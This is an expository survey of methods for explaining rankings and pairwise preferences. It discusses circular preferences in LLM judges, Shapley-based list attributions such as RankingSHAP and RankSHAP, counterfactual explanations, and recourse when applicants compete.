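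Several recent studies have measured how often AI judges' preferences form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences about long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), GPT-4o was more consistent than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Letting the judges reason in writing before answering made them more accurate but also made their preferences more circular. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that an earlier attempt to reduce cycles with six different prompts had limited success.

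Some automatic judges have this problem less than others. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model called JEV on all pairs among 80 responses. Of the 82,160 triples, 639 (0.8%) were circular, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce.

A few cycles would not be a serious objection to scores if the cycles were only noise, since a judge with a fixed score for each item could still produce one by deciding close calls inconsistently. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this explanation on seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Each model saw every pair in both orders and in four wordings, several times over.

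If every item has a fixed score and the noise is independent, a model's choice probabilities must follow a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues found, in nearly every combination of model and task, more violations than a noisy score could explain. The models still broke the rule when the wording and order stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

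This test is stricter than counting cycles. A model that picked A over C only 60% of the time would break the rule without forming any cycle, so one could still put the three items in order. JEV met the strong rule in 80% of triples, but met a weaker one, which requires only that the majority choices form no cycle, in 98%.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, offer another argument against a single noisy score. They had three small models decide which of two homeless households, or which of two emergency patients, should have priority. The share of circular triples stayed about the same as the lists got longer, whereas in their Bradley-Terry simulation it fell roughly as the inverse square of the list's length. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because their lists were random samples from a fixed set of people, and such samples have, on average, the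 same share of circular triples as the whole set. In the simulation, longer lists contained items that were further apart, which made most comparisons easy.

They also found that, of the three models, Qwen2.5-7B produced the most stable rankings from one run to the next on all four datasets, but its preferences were also the most circular on three of them. Getting the same ranking twice is therefore no evidence that a judge's preferences fit a score.

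Chawla and colleagues nevertheless suggest that scores could still explain a model's choices. They propose that the model contains several consistent orderings and that each answer follows one of them. The answers can then conflict, just as voters with consistent views can produce a circular majority. A mixture of up to five score models predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single one in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the runaway car. One ordering they inferred for DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population among 50 cities, and another ranked it 41st. If they are right, each verdict does depend on a score, and anyone explaining it would first have to identify which ordering the model used. They acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the orderings and that correlated noise could produce similar data.

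The evidence supports Hu and colleagues' premise for language-model judges, though in a milder form than "no score exists". A single score fits most triples, but a user who asks about a pair in one of the others may receive an explanation of a preference that the judge does not have. GPT-4o, Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5 have been superseded, and newer judges may well be more consistent.

Using Pref-SHAP on such a judge would not be straightforward either. In principle its value function works for any g, but Hu and colleagues compute it only for one family of models, trained on comparison results. To explain a language model's verdicts, one would have to describe each answer by a set of features, train a preference function to imitate the verdicts, and explain that function, so the explanation could be no more faithful to the verdicts than the function is.

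### A different foil, a different explanation

One objection to pair explanations is that they change with the foil. For example, under the score version of the pair method, Stanford's interdisciplinary work counts for 0.33 points in its favor against Georgia Tech, which has nearly as much of it. Against Michigan, which has about half as much, it counts for 1.79 points and is the main reason Stanford is ahead.

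An explanation should do this when the person asking has named the foil. It becomes a problem when the person explaining chooses the foil. A college, for example, could explain a rejection by comparing the applicant with whichever successful candidate makes the decision look most reasonable. The question "why is Stanford sixth?" names no foil, and there are 188 possible ones with no obvious way to choose among them.

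### Hybrids and correlated features

Hybrids can also be unrealistic. A department with Stanford's AI output and Georgia Tech's theory output could easily exist, but Pliatsika and colleagues also rank people from American census data by age, education, marital status and seven other features. Mixing a teenager with a middle-aged professor could produce a teenager with a doctorate. A published formula gives such a person a meaningful score, but a ranker trained on real people has no similar examples in its training data, so its output may be arbitrary. With documents, the problem of unmatched words also returns.

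Pref-SHAP avoids most impossible combinations by drawing the unknown features from items that resemble A and B on the known ones. When features are correlated, this can give credit to a feature the ranker doesn't use. Suppose a ranker uses only SAT marks, and every applicant's grades happen to equal their SAT mark. Knowing the grades is then as good as knowing the SAT mark, so Pref-SHAP would give grades and the SAT mark half the credit each for A's lead. Drawing the unknown values without regard to the known ones would correctly give grades no credit, but it would bring back the impossible combinations.

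Hu and colleagues describe this as a long-standing, unresolved dispute and say that some researchers think the choice depends on the application. Crediting a feature that the ranker does not use seems the worse error when explaining why it put A above B. It could lead an auditor to conclude that a hiring tool uses race when it only uses something correlated with race. The auditor might still want to know about the correlation, but that is a separate question.

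### Pairs that don't add up

An advantage of subtracting the items' separate attributions is that the explanations of A over B and B over C add up, feature by feature, to the explanation of A over C. Pair explanations don't always add up this way. In the product example, let C = (0, 0). The pair method gives x1 and x2 contributions of 2 and 3 for A over B, and 0.5 and 0.5 for B over C. Adding these gives 2.5 and 3.5, but comparing A with C directly gives 3 and 3, although the total is 6 either way.

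The discrepancy can be small in practice. The contributions of systems add up to −0.64 points across the comparisons of Georgia Tech with Stanford and Stanford with Michigan, while the direct comparison of Georgia Tech with Michigan gives −0.66. But a reader can't know in advance how large the discrepancy will be for a more complicated ranker.

When the judge's preferences are circular, even the totals are no longer additive. If g(A, B), g(B, C) and g(C, A) are all positive, adding them gives A a positive lead over itself, so no set of pair explanations can be combined into a consistent account of the three items. Any ranking of the three must contradict at least one of the preferences. The rule that combined the verdicts then explains that pair's order, and neither pair method examines that rule.

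## Explaining the whole list

Explanations of individual pairs may not combine into a consistent account, so some researchers explain the whole order at once, as a joint outcome of all the items. This approach also suits questions that don't name a second item for comparison, such as "why is Stanford sixth?"

### Changing one article at a time

*Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (ter Hoeve, Schuth and colleagues, 2018) describes LISTEN, a method developed at Blendle, a Dutch news service that sends each user a personal selection of articles. In LISTEN, a feature matters to an item's place if changing that feature changes the ranking.

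They illustrate this with three items and the formula score = 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.5c. Features a and b can take any value from 0 to 1, but c never falls below 0.6. The top item has the maximum on all three features and scores 1.0, while the second scores between 0.7 and 0.8. Feature c contributes most to the top item's score. But lowering c to 0.6 only reduces the score to 0.8, which keeps the item in first place, while lowering b to 0 reduces it to 0.7 and drops the item to second. LISTEN therefore picks b as the most important feature, whereas a score explanation would pick c.

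For each article in a Blendle user's list, LISTEN changes one of the article's nine features, re-ranks the list and compares the new order with the old. It compares them using a measure related to Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top of the list. LISTEN repeats this for several values of every feature and gives the three features that change the order most as the explanation. This took about 30 seconds per article on an ordinary laptop, so ter Hoeve and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate LISTEN. The network took about a millisecond and was 98.7% accurate in testing.

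ter Hoeve and colleagues argue that comparing pairs would miss what LISTEN finds, but their example doesn't show this. Lowering b matters because it puts the first item below the second, and anyone comparing those two items would notice the same thing. They also argue that only a list explanation can be faithful to a ranker trained listwise, although such rankers usually still score items one at a time. Their practical reason is better. Blendle selects 25 articles for each user, which makes 300 pairs, and nobody wants to read 300 explanations.

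A weakness of LISTEN is that it changes only one feature at a time. If either of two features would be enough to keep an article in first place, changing one of them doesn't alter the ranking, so LISTEN assigns no importance to either.

### A few features that reproduce the order

Singh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Valid Explanations for Learning to Rank Models*, look instead for a small set of features that could have produced the list without the others. They judge a set F by two measures:

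validity(F) = τ(order from F alone, original order)

completeness(F) = −τ(order from all the other features, original order)

A valid set is enough to rebuild the ranking. If a set is complete, the ranking falls apart without it.

Testing every set is impractical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten features out of 100. Singh and colleagues therefore add one feature at a time. They sample pairs of items from the list and choose the feature that best puts the higher-ranked item of each pair ahead. Their best version then sets aside the pairs that are already safely in order and chooses the next feature based on the rest. This makes it less likely to choose several versions of the same feature.

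They tested the search on MQ2008, a public dataset of search queries with 46 features per document, and limited each explanation to five features. For comparison, they took the five features with the highest SHAP values, either for the top document or summed over the top five documents. They also tried every set of three features to find the best set.

| Ranker's training | Five random features | SHAP, better version | Search, up to five features | Best three features |
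|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Pairwise | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Listwise | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.76 |

The search clearly beats SHAP in validity. For one query, the five features it found reproduced the order perfectly, while SHAP's five reached a tau of only 0.27. SHAP's features all measured how well the words matched, but the search's features included PageRank, which measures how many important pages link to a page. The search still misses a lot, however. The last column shows that the best three features do far better than the five it finds.

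The completeness figures raise a more basic problem, because two separate groups of features could each serve as "the reason" for the ranking. For the ranker trained on pairs, the five chosen features reproduce the order with a tau of 0.62, and the other 41 overlap with them so much that they reach the same tau on their own. Singh and colleagues recognise that a valid set need not be complete, and they leave the search for sets that are both valid and complete to future work.

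### Imitating the list with simpler rankers

*Rank-LIME* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) adapts LIME to an output that is an order instead of a number. It alters the words of a whole set of documents, runs the ranker on each altered set, and looks for word weights that reproduce the resulting orders. Kendall's tau and NDCG change in jumps, which makes them unsuitable for this kind of fitting, so *Rank-LIME* uses smooth approximations of them. It also groups words that tend to occur together and alters each group as a unit, which avoids very unnatural documents.

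They tested the method on 50 queries from MS MARCO, a large collection of Bing searches and text passages. The rankers were BM25 and two neural rankers based on the language models BERT and T5. To measure fidelity, they ranked each query's ten documents by the weights of the words in them and compared that order with the ranker's. Rank-LIME reached a tau of 0.61 for BM25, 0.47 for BERT and 0.48 for T5.

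The closest competitor explains every pair in the list with EXS and adds up the results, giving more weight to pairs further apart in the ranking. It scored 0.56, 0.42 and 0.41, so explaining the list as a whole had a modest advantage over adding up pair explanations. A ranker whose score for each document depends on the other documents would be a better case for list explanations, since removing a third document could then swap the order of A and B.

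A single simple model may be too crude to imitate a neural ranker. Singh and Anand had earlier used one ranker that counts matching words, adding words to the query until its order resembled the neural ranker's. Lyu and Anand (2023), in *Listwise Explanations for Ranking Models Using Multiple Explainers*, use three simple rankers:

- one that counts matching words
- one that counts them but gives more weight to early paragraphs
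- one that compares the meanings of words

The program samples 500 pairs of documents from the list and collects 200 candidate words from the documents. For each simple ranker, it calculates how far each word moves the right document in each pair ahead of the other. It then chooses up to ten words that together put as many pairs as possible in the right order. For the query "bobcat", the chosen words covered the animal, hunting, a basketball team and a machinery maker.

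Lyu and Anand report that this covers 85% to 88% of all pairs for three neural rankers on two datasets, compared with 53% to 63% for the method with one simple ranker. But they count a pair as covered if any of the three simple rankers orders it the way the neural ranker does. If two simple rankers order a pair differently, one of them must match the neural ranker, so the pair always counts as covered. Three independent coin tosses would cover 87.5% of pairs by this standard. The three rankers are not independent, so 87.5% is only a rough comparison, but the original query with no added words already covers 80% to 82%. The evidence is better for pairs with clearly different scores, where coverage reaches 97% for BERT on one dataset.

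### Hiding a feature from every item

Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, apply Shapley's formula to the list itself. For each set of features S, their method computes the value function in three steps:

1. Keep the features in S and replace every other feature with a substitute value, using the same substitute for all the items.
2. Let the ranker re-rank the altered items.
3. Compute Kendall's tau between the new order and the original one.

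The method averages the result over substitute values from a sample of background data. A feature's attribution is its average contribution to preserving the original order.

For example, three of the college applicants, Dia, Eli and Kat, score 4.4, 4.2 and 4.0. If all three get the same substitute value for a feature, that feature no longer affects their order. In the table, a tied pair counts as zero, halfway between right and wrong.

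| Features kept | Resulting order | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| None | All tied | 0 |
| Grades | Dia and Kat tied, then Eli | 0 |
| SAT | Eli, then Dia and Kat tied | 0 |
| Essay | Dia, Eli, Kat | 1 |
| Grades and SAT | All tied | 0 |
| Grades and essay | Dia, Kat, Eli | 0.33 |
| SAT and essay | Eli, Dia, Kat | 0.33 |
| All three | Dia, Eli, Kat | 1 |

The essay contributes 1 when it is added first, 0.33 when it is added second and 1 when it is added last, so its attribution is 0.78. Grades and the SAT get 0.11 each. The college's formula gives the essay half the weight of grades or the SAT, but only the essay puts all three applicants in the right order on its own.

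The attributions depend on how the program orders tied applicants. If it left them in their original order, hiding every feature would also give a tau of 1, and the attributions would have to add up to zero.

### A test with built-in biases

To check whether RankingSHAP finds the right features, Heuss and colleagues wrote a biased hiring formula. It adds up a candidate's skills, experience and grade, converting the grade to a common scale because universities grade differently. It then multiplies the total by 0.1 if the candidate doesn't meet the job requirements, unless they graduated from one favoured university. For graduates of another university, it multiplies the total by 0.7. Heuss and colleagues used the formula to rank five small groups of candidates, then compared RankingSHAP with ordinary SHAP applied to the scores and with a method that searches for two important features.

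The most revealing group consists of three candidates who all meet the requirements. Meeting them is the most important feature for each candidate's score, because failing would reduce the score by 90%. SHAP therefore gives the requirements a high value. But the order of these three candidates would be the same if they all failed, so RankingSHAP gives the requirements a value close to zero.

In another group, the candidate with the best record, worth 2.27 points, is a graduate of the disfavoured university. The penalty cuts this score to 1.59, below two qualified rivals with 2.18 and 1.67. Only RankingSHAP gave the university more weight in this group than in an otherwise similar group without this candidate. All three methods detected the bias towards the favoured university.

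A high value for the university doesn't prove bias, though. RankingSHAP also gave the university more weight in a group with graduates from several countries, where the ranker needed it to interpret the grades. The attributions show that the university mattered more in one list than in another, but not which candidate it helped or harmed. Heuss and colleagues therefore recommend comparing lists and then examining the unusual ones more closely.

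RankingSHAP can also credit a feature that all the items share. In the group used as the standard of comparison, all three candidates attended the same American university, yet the university gets a positive value because the substitute might be a German university, where 1 is the best grade and 4 the worst passing one. That substitution would reverse the order of the grades. Heuss and colleagues expected this result, and the university does matter to the computation. But a university they all attended can't explain why one candidate ranks above another, so the attribution fails Lipton's condition.

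Heuss and colleagues also ran a larger test on MQ2008 and on MSLR, a dataset with 136 features. On MSLR, RankingSHAP placed the three most important features an average of 0.7 places from their correct positions, compared with 13.2 for the best version of Rank-LIME and 24.1 for SHAP. However, the "correct" positions came from a much longer computation of the same quantity that RankingSHAP estimates. The test therefore shows that RankingSHAP estimates this quantity well from a limited sample, but not that it is the right quantity to estimate.

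### Dividing quality instead of order

*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) also hides features from the whole list, but its value function is NDCG. The features are words, and hiding one means deleting it from the query and every document.

They restate Shapley's efficiency, symmetry and dummy axioms, with the quality of the ranking as the total to be divided among the features. They replace additivity with a fourth condition, monotonicity, which compares two rankers. If a feature always adds at least as much quality in the first ranker as in the second, its attribution must be at least as large in the first as in the second.

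They add two conditions for the measure of quality itself. It must never fall when a document's relevance rises, or when a more relevant document moves above a less relevant one. They claim that a measure meets both conditions only if it is a sum, over the places in the list, of a relevance term times a position term, but the square of DCG meets both and is not such a sum. NDCG, their preferred measure, breaks the first condition. A list with relevance grades 1 and 0 has an NDCG of 1, but raising the second grade to 2 lowers it to 0.86, because the more relevant document is now ranked second. This matters little if the relevance grades stay fixed throughout an explanation.

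Chowdhury and colleagues compared the methods on 250 queries each from MS MARCO and Robust04, a collection of news articles. They kept the seven strongest words from each explanation and ranked the documents using the attributions as word weights. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely this ranking matched the ranker's own.

| Ranker and data | Documents | EXS | Rank-LIME | RankingSHAP | RankSHAP |
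|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MS MARCO | 10 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| BERT, MS MARCO | 100 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| BM25, MS MARCO | 10 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| BM25, MS MARCO | 100 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| BERT, Robust04 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| BERT, Robust04 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| BM25, Robust04 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| BM25, Robust04 | 100 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

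RankSHAP leads in every row, but the Robust04 results for neural rankers deserve some caution. The six RankSHAP figures that Chowdhury and colleagues report for BERT on Robust04 are identical to those on MS MARCO, as are the six for T5. Two different collections are unlikely to give twelve matching results, so this may be a copying error. The BM25 figures differ between the collections and show a similar lead for RankSHAP.

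The test also suits neither method well, because a word that pushes documents down can be essential to the order. Both methods would then give that word a positive attribution, and using the attribution as a weight would push the same documents up.

### Does RankingSHAP break Shapley's axioms?

Heuss and colleagues are right that RankingSHAP inherits Shapley's axioms from SHAP, although Chowdhury and colleagues say that it violates all four of their conditions. Shapley's theorem applies to any rule that gives each set of features a number, and Kendall's tau with the original order is such a rule. In the example with three applicants, the attributions of 0.78, 0.11 and 0.11 add up to 1, the difference between tau with all the features and tau with none.

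The criticism concerns a procedure that RankingSHAP doesn't use. To estimate Shapley values, SHAP fits a simple additive model to the results for many sets of features. Chowdhury and colleagues describe RankingSHAP as fitting this model by minimising the square of tau between its order and the ranker's, which would favour a model whose order had no relation to the ranker's. The algorithm given by Heuss and colleagues first computes tau between the altered order and the original one. SHAP then fits a sum of attributions to that number in the usual way.

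Chowdhury and colleagues' formula for their own fitting step has a similar problem. It compares the NDCG of the ranker's order with that of the simple model's order. Doubling every attribution would leave the simple model's order unchanged, so the formula can't ensure that the attributions have the right total. RankSHAP's exact values do satisfy the axioms, for the same reason that RankingSHAP's do. In practice both methods rely on sampling, so they satisfy the axioms only approximately.

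Chowdhury and colleagues also argue that NDCG suits the axioms because it is a sum over documents. But the axioms concern features, and they hold whether or not the value function is such a sum.

RankingSHAP divides agreement with the ranker's order among the features, while RankSHAP divides the quality of that order. Suppose a list contains only Dia and Eli, and a human judge considers Eli the only suitable candidate. Without grades, the college's formula would put Eli first, by 2.6 points to 2.4. Grades therefore help keep Dia on top, so RankingSHAP gives them a positive value. RankSHAP, with relevance based on the judge's opinion, gives them a negative value because they help lower NDCG from 1 to 0.63. RankingSHAP's explanation would suit Eli, who wants to know why Dia is ahead, while RankSHAP's would suit a developer who wants to know which features are making the ranking worse.

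Human judgments are often unavailable, so Chowdhury and colleagues suggest using the ranker's own scores to measure relevance. This makes the original order ideal by definition, so RankSHAP also measures departures from it, giving more weight to the top places and to large differences in score. The result depends on where the score scale starts. With relevance scores of 4.4 and 4.2, swapping Dia and Eli lowers NDCG by 0.01. If the college subtracted 4 from every score, the order and the gap would stay the same, but the swap would lower NDCG by 0.14.

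One of Chowdhury and colleagues' results suggests that their tests measured more than the order of the documents, which may account for part of RankSHAP's lead. They also tried RankSHAP with cumulative gain, which adds up the documents' relevance and ignores their positions. Every order of the same 100 documents has the same cumulative gain, so every word should get an attribution of zero. Yet this version reached a fidelity of 0.39 for BM25 on MS MARCO, compared with 0.31 for RankingSHAP. The most likely explanation is that the relevance scores changed as words were removed, which would let RankSHAP use information about scores that RankingSHAP ignores.

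### When exact attribution is feasible

Both methods estimate their attributions from samples because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, reaching about 10^41 for MSLR's 136 features. In *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions*, Standke, Tziavelis and colleagues (2026) examine when exact attributions can be computed without going through every combination. They study tables whose rows are ranked by a simple rule, such as the sum of the columns, the largest or smallest entry, or the first column with later columns breaking ties. Their results cover the importance of each column's weight and also the importance of whole columns, which is what RankingSHAP estimates.

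Whether the computation is feasible depends on the value function. Kendall's tau is feasible for most of these rules because it compares items in pairs. Its average over many combinations depends only on how often A ranks above B, for each pair of items A and B. When the score is a sum of columns, a program can work this out one column at a time by tracking the possible score differences between A and B. If the entries and weights are small whole numbers, many combinations give the same difference, so the program can count them together.

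Explaining an item's position is feasible in the same cases, because an item's place is one more than the number of items ahead of it, which is also a sum over pairs. Explaining whether an item reaches the top k, or the largest number of places that any item moves, is usually much harder, because each depends on several comparisons at once. Standke and colleagues prove that these problems are #P-hard for most of the rules, so a fast exact method would also solve a huge class of counting problems that have no known fast exact solution. For the top k, the exception is a ranking by largest entry, highest first, with k fixed in advance.

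If a ranker adds up columns that contain large or very precise numbers, dividing the fact that A is ahead of B among the features is #P-hard, even for a single pair. Few combinations then give the same score difference, so few can be counted together. For the same ranker, dividing the score difference itself takes only one multiplication per feature after subtracting B's values from A's.

These results matter less in practice than they might seem to. Every case is feasible when the number of columns is small and fixed. Sampling also gives good estimates in all the cases that Standke and colleagues study, if an error of fixed size is acceptable. The results don't cover NDCG or neural rankers.

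### One pair in the list

A list explanation may say little about the pair someone is asking about. Kendall's tau is an average over pairs, and by Shapley's additivity axiom, RankingSHAP's attributions are therefore averages over pairs too. For the three applicants, the separate pairs look like this:

| | Grades | SAT | Essay | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dia above Eli | +1.17 | −0.83 | +0.67 | 1 |
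| Dia above Kat | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Eli above Kat | −0.83 | +1.17 | +0.67 | 1 |
| Whole list | +0.11 | +0.11 | +0.78 | 1 |

Grades are the main reason Dia ranks above Eli, but they favor Kat over Eli, and the two effects nearly cancel out in the explanation of the whole list. If Eli asked why Dia was ahead and received this explanation, the answer would be "mostly the essay". It would leave out that Dia's grades counted for more than the essay and that Eli's better SAT score almost made up for them.

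One remedy is to report the result for the pair before averaging. RankingSHAP lets the user choose the value function, and Heuss and colleagues suggest versions for the top k, for one document's position and for comparing two groups of documents. If each group contains one document, the result is an explanation of that pair. The rest of the list then doesn't affect the explanation if the ranker scores each item separately.

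RankSHAP's attributions don't split up in this way, because the effect of a swap on NDCG depends on where in the list it happens, and that depends on all the other documents.

The method with three simple rankers can also explain why one item in a pair ranks above the other, because it begins by calculating each word's effect on each pair. Lyu and Anand did this for two results of the search "keyboard review", one page about musical keyboards and one about computer keyboards. BERT ranked the musical page higher, while DPR, another neural ranker, ranked the computer page higher. The method selected a different set of words for each ranker, consistent with their opposite orderings.

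## Explaining by the change that would reverse the order

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different order, whereas most of the methods so far divide the credit for an order among features or words. If Eli asks why Dia ranks higher, the college could answer that one more point for the essay would have tied Eli with Dia. Supporters of this approach think the best answer to "why A above B?" is the smallest change that would have put B above A.

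### The smallest change

If only B may change, the task is to

minimise c(B, B′) subject to s(B′) ≥ s(A),

where B′ is an altered version of B and c(B, B′) is the cost of turning B into B′. The condition guarantees at least a tie. Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, use the same formula for people competing for k places, with the k-th highest score instead of s(A).

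One can also look for the least that A would have to lose to fall below B. Another option is to change something outside the two items, such as the search query or a user's history in a recommender. Such a change moves both scores, so the condition for a reversal has to compare the two new scores. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025) points out that pushing an item's score below a fixed threshold isn't enough, because the same change might lower every score and leave the order as it was.

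The set of competitors can change too. If Bob withdrew, Fay would get an interview. But when a ranker scores each item separately, removing a third item can never put B above A.

### What would Eli need?

Eli trails Dia by 0.2 points, with 4 for grades, 5 for the SAT and 3 for the essay. Several changes would close the gap:

| Change to Eli's file | New score | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Grades from 4 to 4.5 | 4.4 | Yes |
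| Essay from 3 to 4 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Grades from 4 to 4.4 and essay from 3 to 3.2 | 4.4 | If the college gives fractional marks |
| SAT from 5 to 5.5 | 4.4 | No, if the scale ends at 5 |

Which of these changes is smallest depends on how we measure them. Changing grades by half a point is the smallest in total points, but it ties with changing the essay in the number of features changed. *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (2021) combines the two measures by penalising both the size of a change and the number of features it touches.

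A third option is to add up the squares of the changes, which makes one large change more expensive than several small ones. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments*, show that the cheapest change is then

change = (gap / sum of squared weights) × weights,

counting only the features that the person can alter. For Eli, the gap is 0.2 and the squared weights of grades and essay add up to 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2. The cheapest change is therefore 0.4 points for grades and 0.2 for the essay, as in the third row.

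Whether a person can make a change matters as much as how hard it would be. If Eli has left school, Eli can no longer change the grades, only the essay. Yang and Zhu note that if a formula gives no weight to anything a rejected person can change, no effort will help.

None of the feasible answers includes the SAT, although it was one of the two largest entries when we subtracted Eli's attributions from Dia's. A counterfactual can also cite a feature that A and B share. Fay has the same SAT mark as Dia and could draw level by raising it half a point. Raising the mark is sound advice for Fay, but it fails Lipton's condition as an explanation of Dia's lead.

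One remedy is to consider only changes in which the two items swap feature values. *Comparative Explanations via Counterfactual Reasoning in Recommendations* (2025) looks for the smallest set of values that would reverse the order if A and B swapped them. Swapping equal values changes nothing, so the explanation leaves out features on which the items match. Dia and Eli would change places if they swapped either grades or essays, so even this method allows two explanations.

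### Removing sentences and extending queries

Documents have no short list of marks to adjust, so search researchers have to decide what counts as one change. Rorseth, Kargar and colleagues (2023), in *CREDENCE*, describe a tool that offers several kinds of counterfactual for a document in the top k results:

- Edited document: the fewest sentences whose removal would push the document out of the top k.
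- Edited query: the fewest words from the document that would lift it to a chosen place if the user added them to the query.
- Similar document: a real document that closely resembles the chosen one but ranks below the top k.

Users can also edit the text themselves and run the ranker again. To explain a particular pair, one can set k to one less than B's rank, so that A has to fall below B.

To find an edited document, the program gives each sentence a point for every query word in it. It tries removing single sentences, starting with the highest-scoring, then pairs, then groups of three, and re-ranks the document each time. Because it tests every removal of one size before trying a larger one, the first removal that works uses the fewest sentences possible. This can take a long time, since a document of 30 sentences has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. The search for edited queries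 works the same way, but it starts with words that are frequent in the document and rare in the other results.

Rorseth and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a fake news article about microchips in vaccines. The article came third for the query "covid outbreak" with monoT5, a neural ranker. Removing the two sentences containing "covid" and "outbreak" dropped it to 11th. Adding "5G" to the query raised it to second, and adding "5G microchip" raised it to first. The similar document was a near copy without the words "covid" and "outbreak". These results suggest that the ranker relied heavily on literal matches for this article, but this is a single example, and Rorseth and colleagues report no wider test.

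### Which words does a document lack?

Deleting sentences helps explain why a document ranks high. The owner of a document that ranks low would rather know what is missing. Chandna and Sen (2024), in *A Counterfactual Explanation Framework for Retrieval Models*, look for words that would bring a document into the top K results:

1. They take the top K documents for a query and K others, and collect the ten most important words from each. This gives a vocabulary of about 150 to 180 words.
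2. They train a simple classifier to predict, from how often each of these words occurs, whether a document is in the top K.
3. They adjust the word counts of the low-ranked document until the classifier predicts that it belongs in the top K, while keeping the counts close to the original. They keep only solutions that add words.

They tested the method on three collections, using 100 queries from each and five documents per query from outside the top ten. For comparison, they tried adding the query words that a document lacked, or common words from the top five results. The table gives the share of MS MARCO passages that rose in the ranking, with logistic regression as the classifier in their method.

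| Ranker | Missing query words | Words from top results | Chandna and Sen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 50% | 42% | 69% |
| DRMM | 48% | 42% | 68% |
| DSSM | 49% | 35% | 62% |
| ColBERT | 56% | 48% | 75% |
| monoT5 | 52% | 75% | 82% |
| SPLADE | 49% | 71% | 80% |

Chandna and Sen count any rise as a success, even from 60th to 59th, so these figures don't show how often a document entered the top K, which was the original question. The changes are also not small. For monoT5, the method added an average of 13 words to passages that average 65. On a collection of news articles, the method lost its lead over using words from the top results for monoT5, with both at 75%.

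The results for missing query words are hard to believe. BM25 scores a passage higher when it contains more of the query's words, so adding several missing ones should nearly always raise its rank, yet only half of the passages rose. For monoT5, this method supposedly added ten words per passage, although the queries average six words. The comparison with words from the top results is therefore more useful.

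These failures show why a counterfactual should be tested on the ranker itself. Every solution is meant to satisfy the classifier, but the classifier learned from only a few dozen documents, and about one passage in five still didn't rise in monoT5's ranking.

### Changing the user's history

Personalised recommendations depend on what a user has watched, bought or liked, so that history is a natural thing to change when explaining a ranking. *Why This, Not That?* (Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues, 2026) answers the question "Why is item T ranked higher than item C?" with a set of past items whose removal would reverse the order. In its example, a film recommender ranks *Alien* above *Braveheart*, and removing *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* from the user's history puts *Braveheart* first.

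They train a neural network to score each item in the history by how much it favours T over C. They then remove the top tenth of the history, the top two tenths and so on, until the order changes. Across three datasets and two recommenders, this reversed the order for 77% to 92% of users and removed 7 to 24 items on average. Combining two separate explanations, one for T and one for C, succeeded for only 63% to 82% and removed 10 to 31 items. This is some evidence for explaining pairs directly. But removing a tenth of the history at a time can easily remove more items than necessary.

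Some reversals may be impossible. Varasteh and colleagues doubt that any realistic history would make a recommender for a general American audience rank Abbas Kiarostami's *Taste of Cherry* above *Barbie*. Other reversals depend on removing very popular items from a user's history, and the user may find it hard to imagine never having seen *Star Wars* or *Titanic*. When Varasteh and colleagues trained the network without the most popular 15% of items, the share of users with an explanation fell from 87% to 24% for one recommender on the music data.

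A list of 24 films is also a poor explanation for a person. Varasteh and colleagues suggest summarising such lists, for example as "25 Marvel action films". *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) has a language model write a short explanation from the removed items and a sample of the remaining history.

### When everyone takes the advice

Researchers use the term "algorithmic recourse" for advice on how to reverse a decision. Most of their work assumes that the standard stays the same while a person improves, which is unrealistic when people compete for a fixed number of places. The college interviews four people, and the fourth has a score of 4.2. It could correctly tell Kat, Leo and Osi that a score of 4.2 would have tied each of them for the last interview. But if all three reached that score, they would tie with Eli and Fay, and five people would be competing for one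 interview.

The counterfactuals would still be true of the original ranking, in which nobody else had changed, and would be wrong only as advice about the next ranking.

Fonseca and colleagues found that advice to rejected applicants was reliable in only a few of their simulated settings. In *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025) later simulated repeated rounds in which successful applicants leave and new ones arrive. Of the people who reached the previous round's threshold and reapplied, only about 40% got in. They then trained a program to choose a higher target, which made the advice more reliable, but fewer people managed to follow it. This trade-off worsened when the advice had to stay valid for several rounds.

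*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) simulates a setting in which people who have already been accepted compete again. In these simulations, telling rejected people to reach the old threshold worked barely better than doing nothing. This follows almost directly from the set-up, since the people already above the threshold fill all the places.

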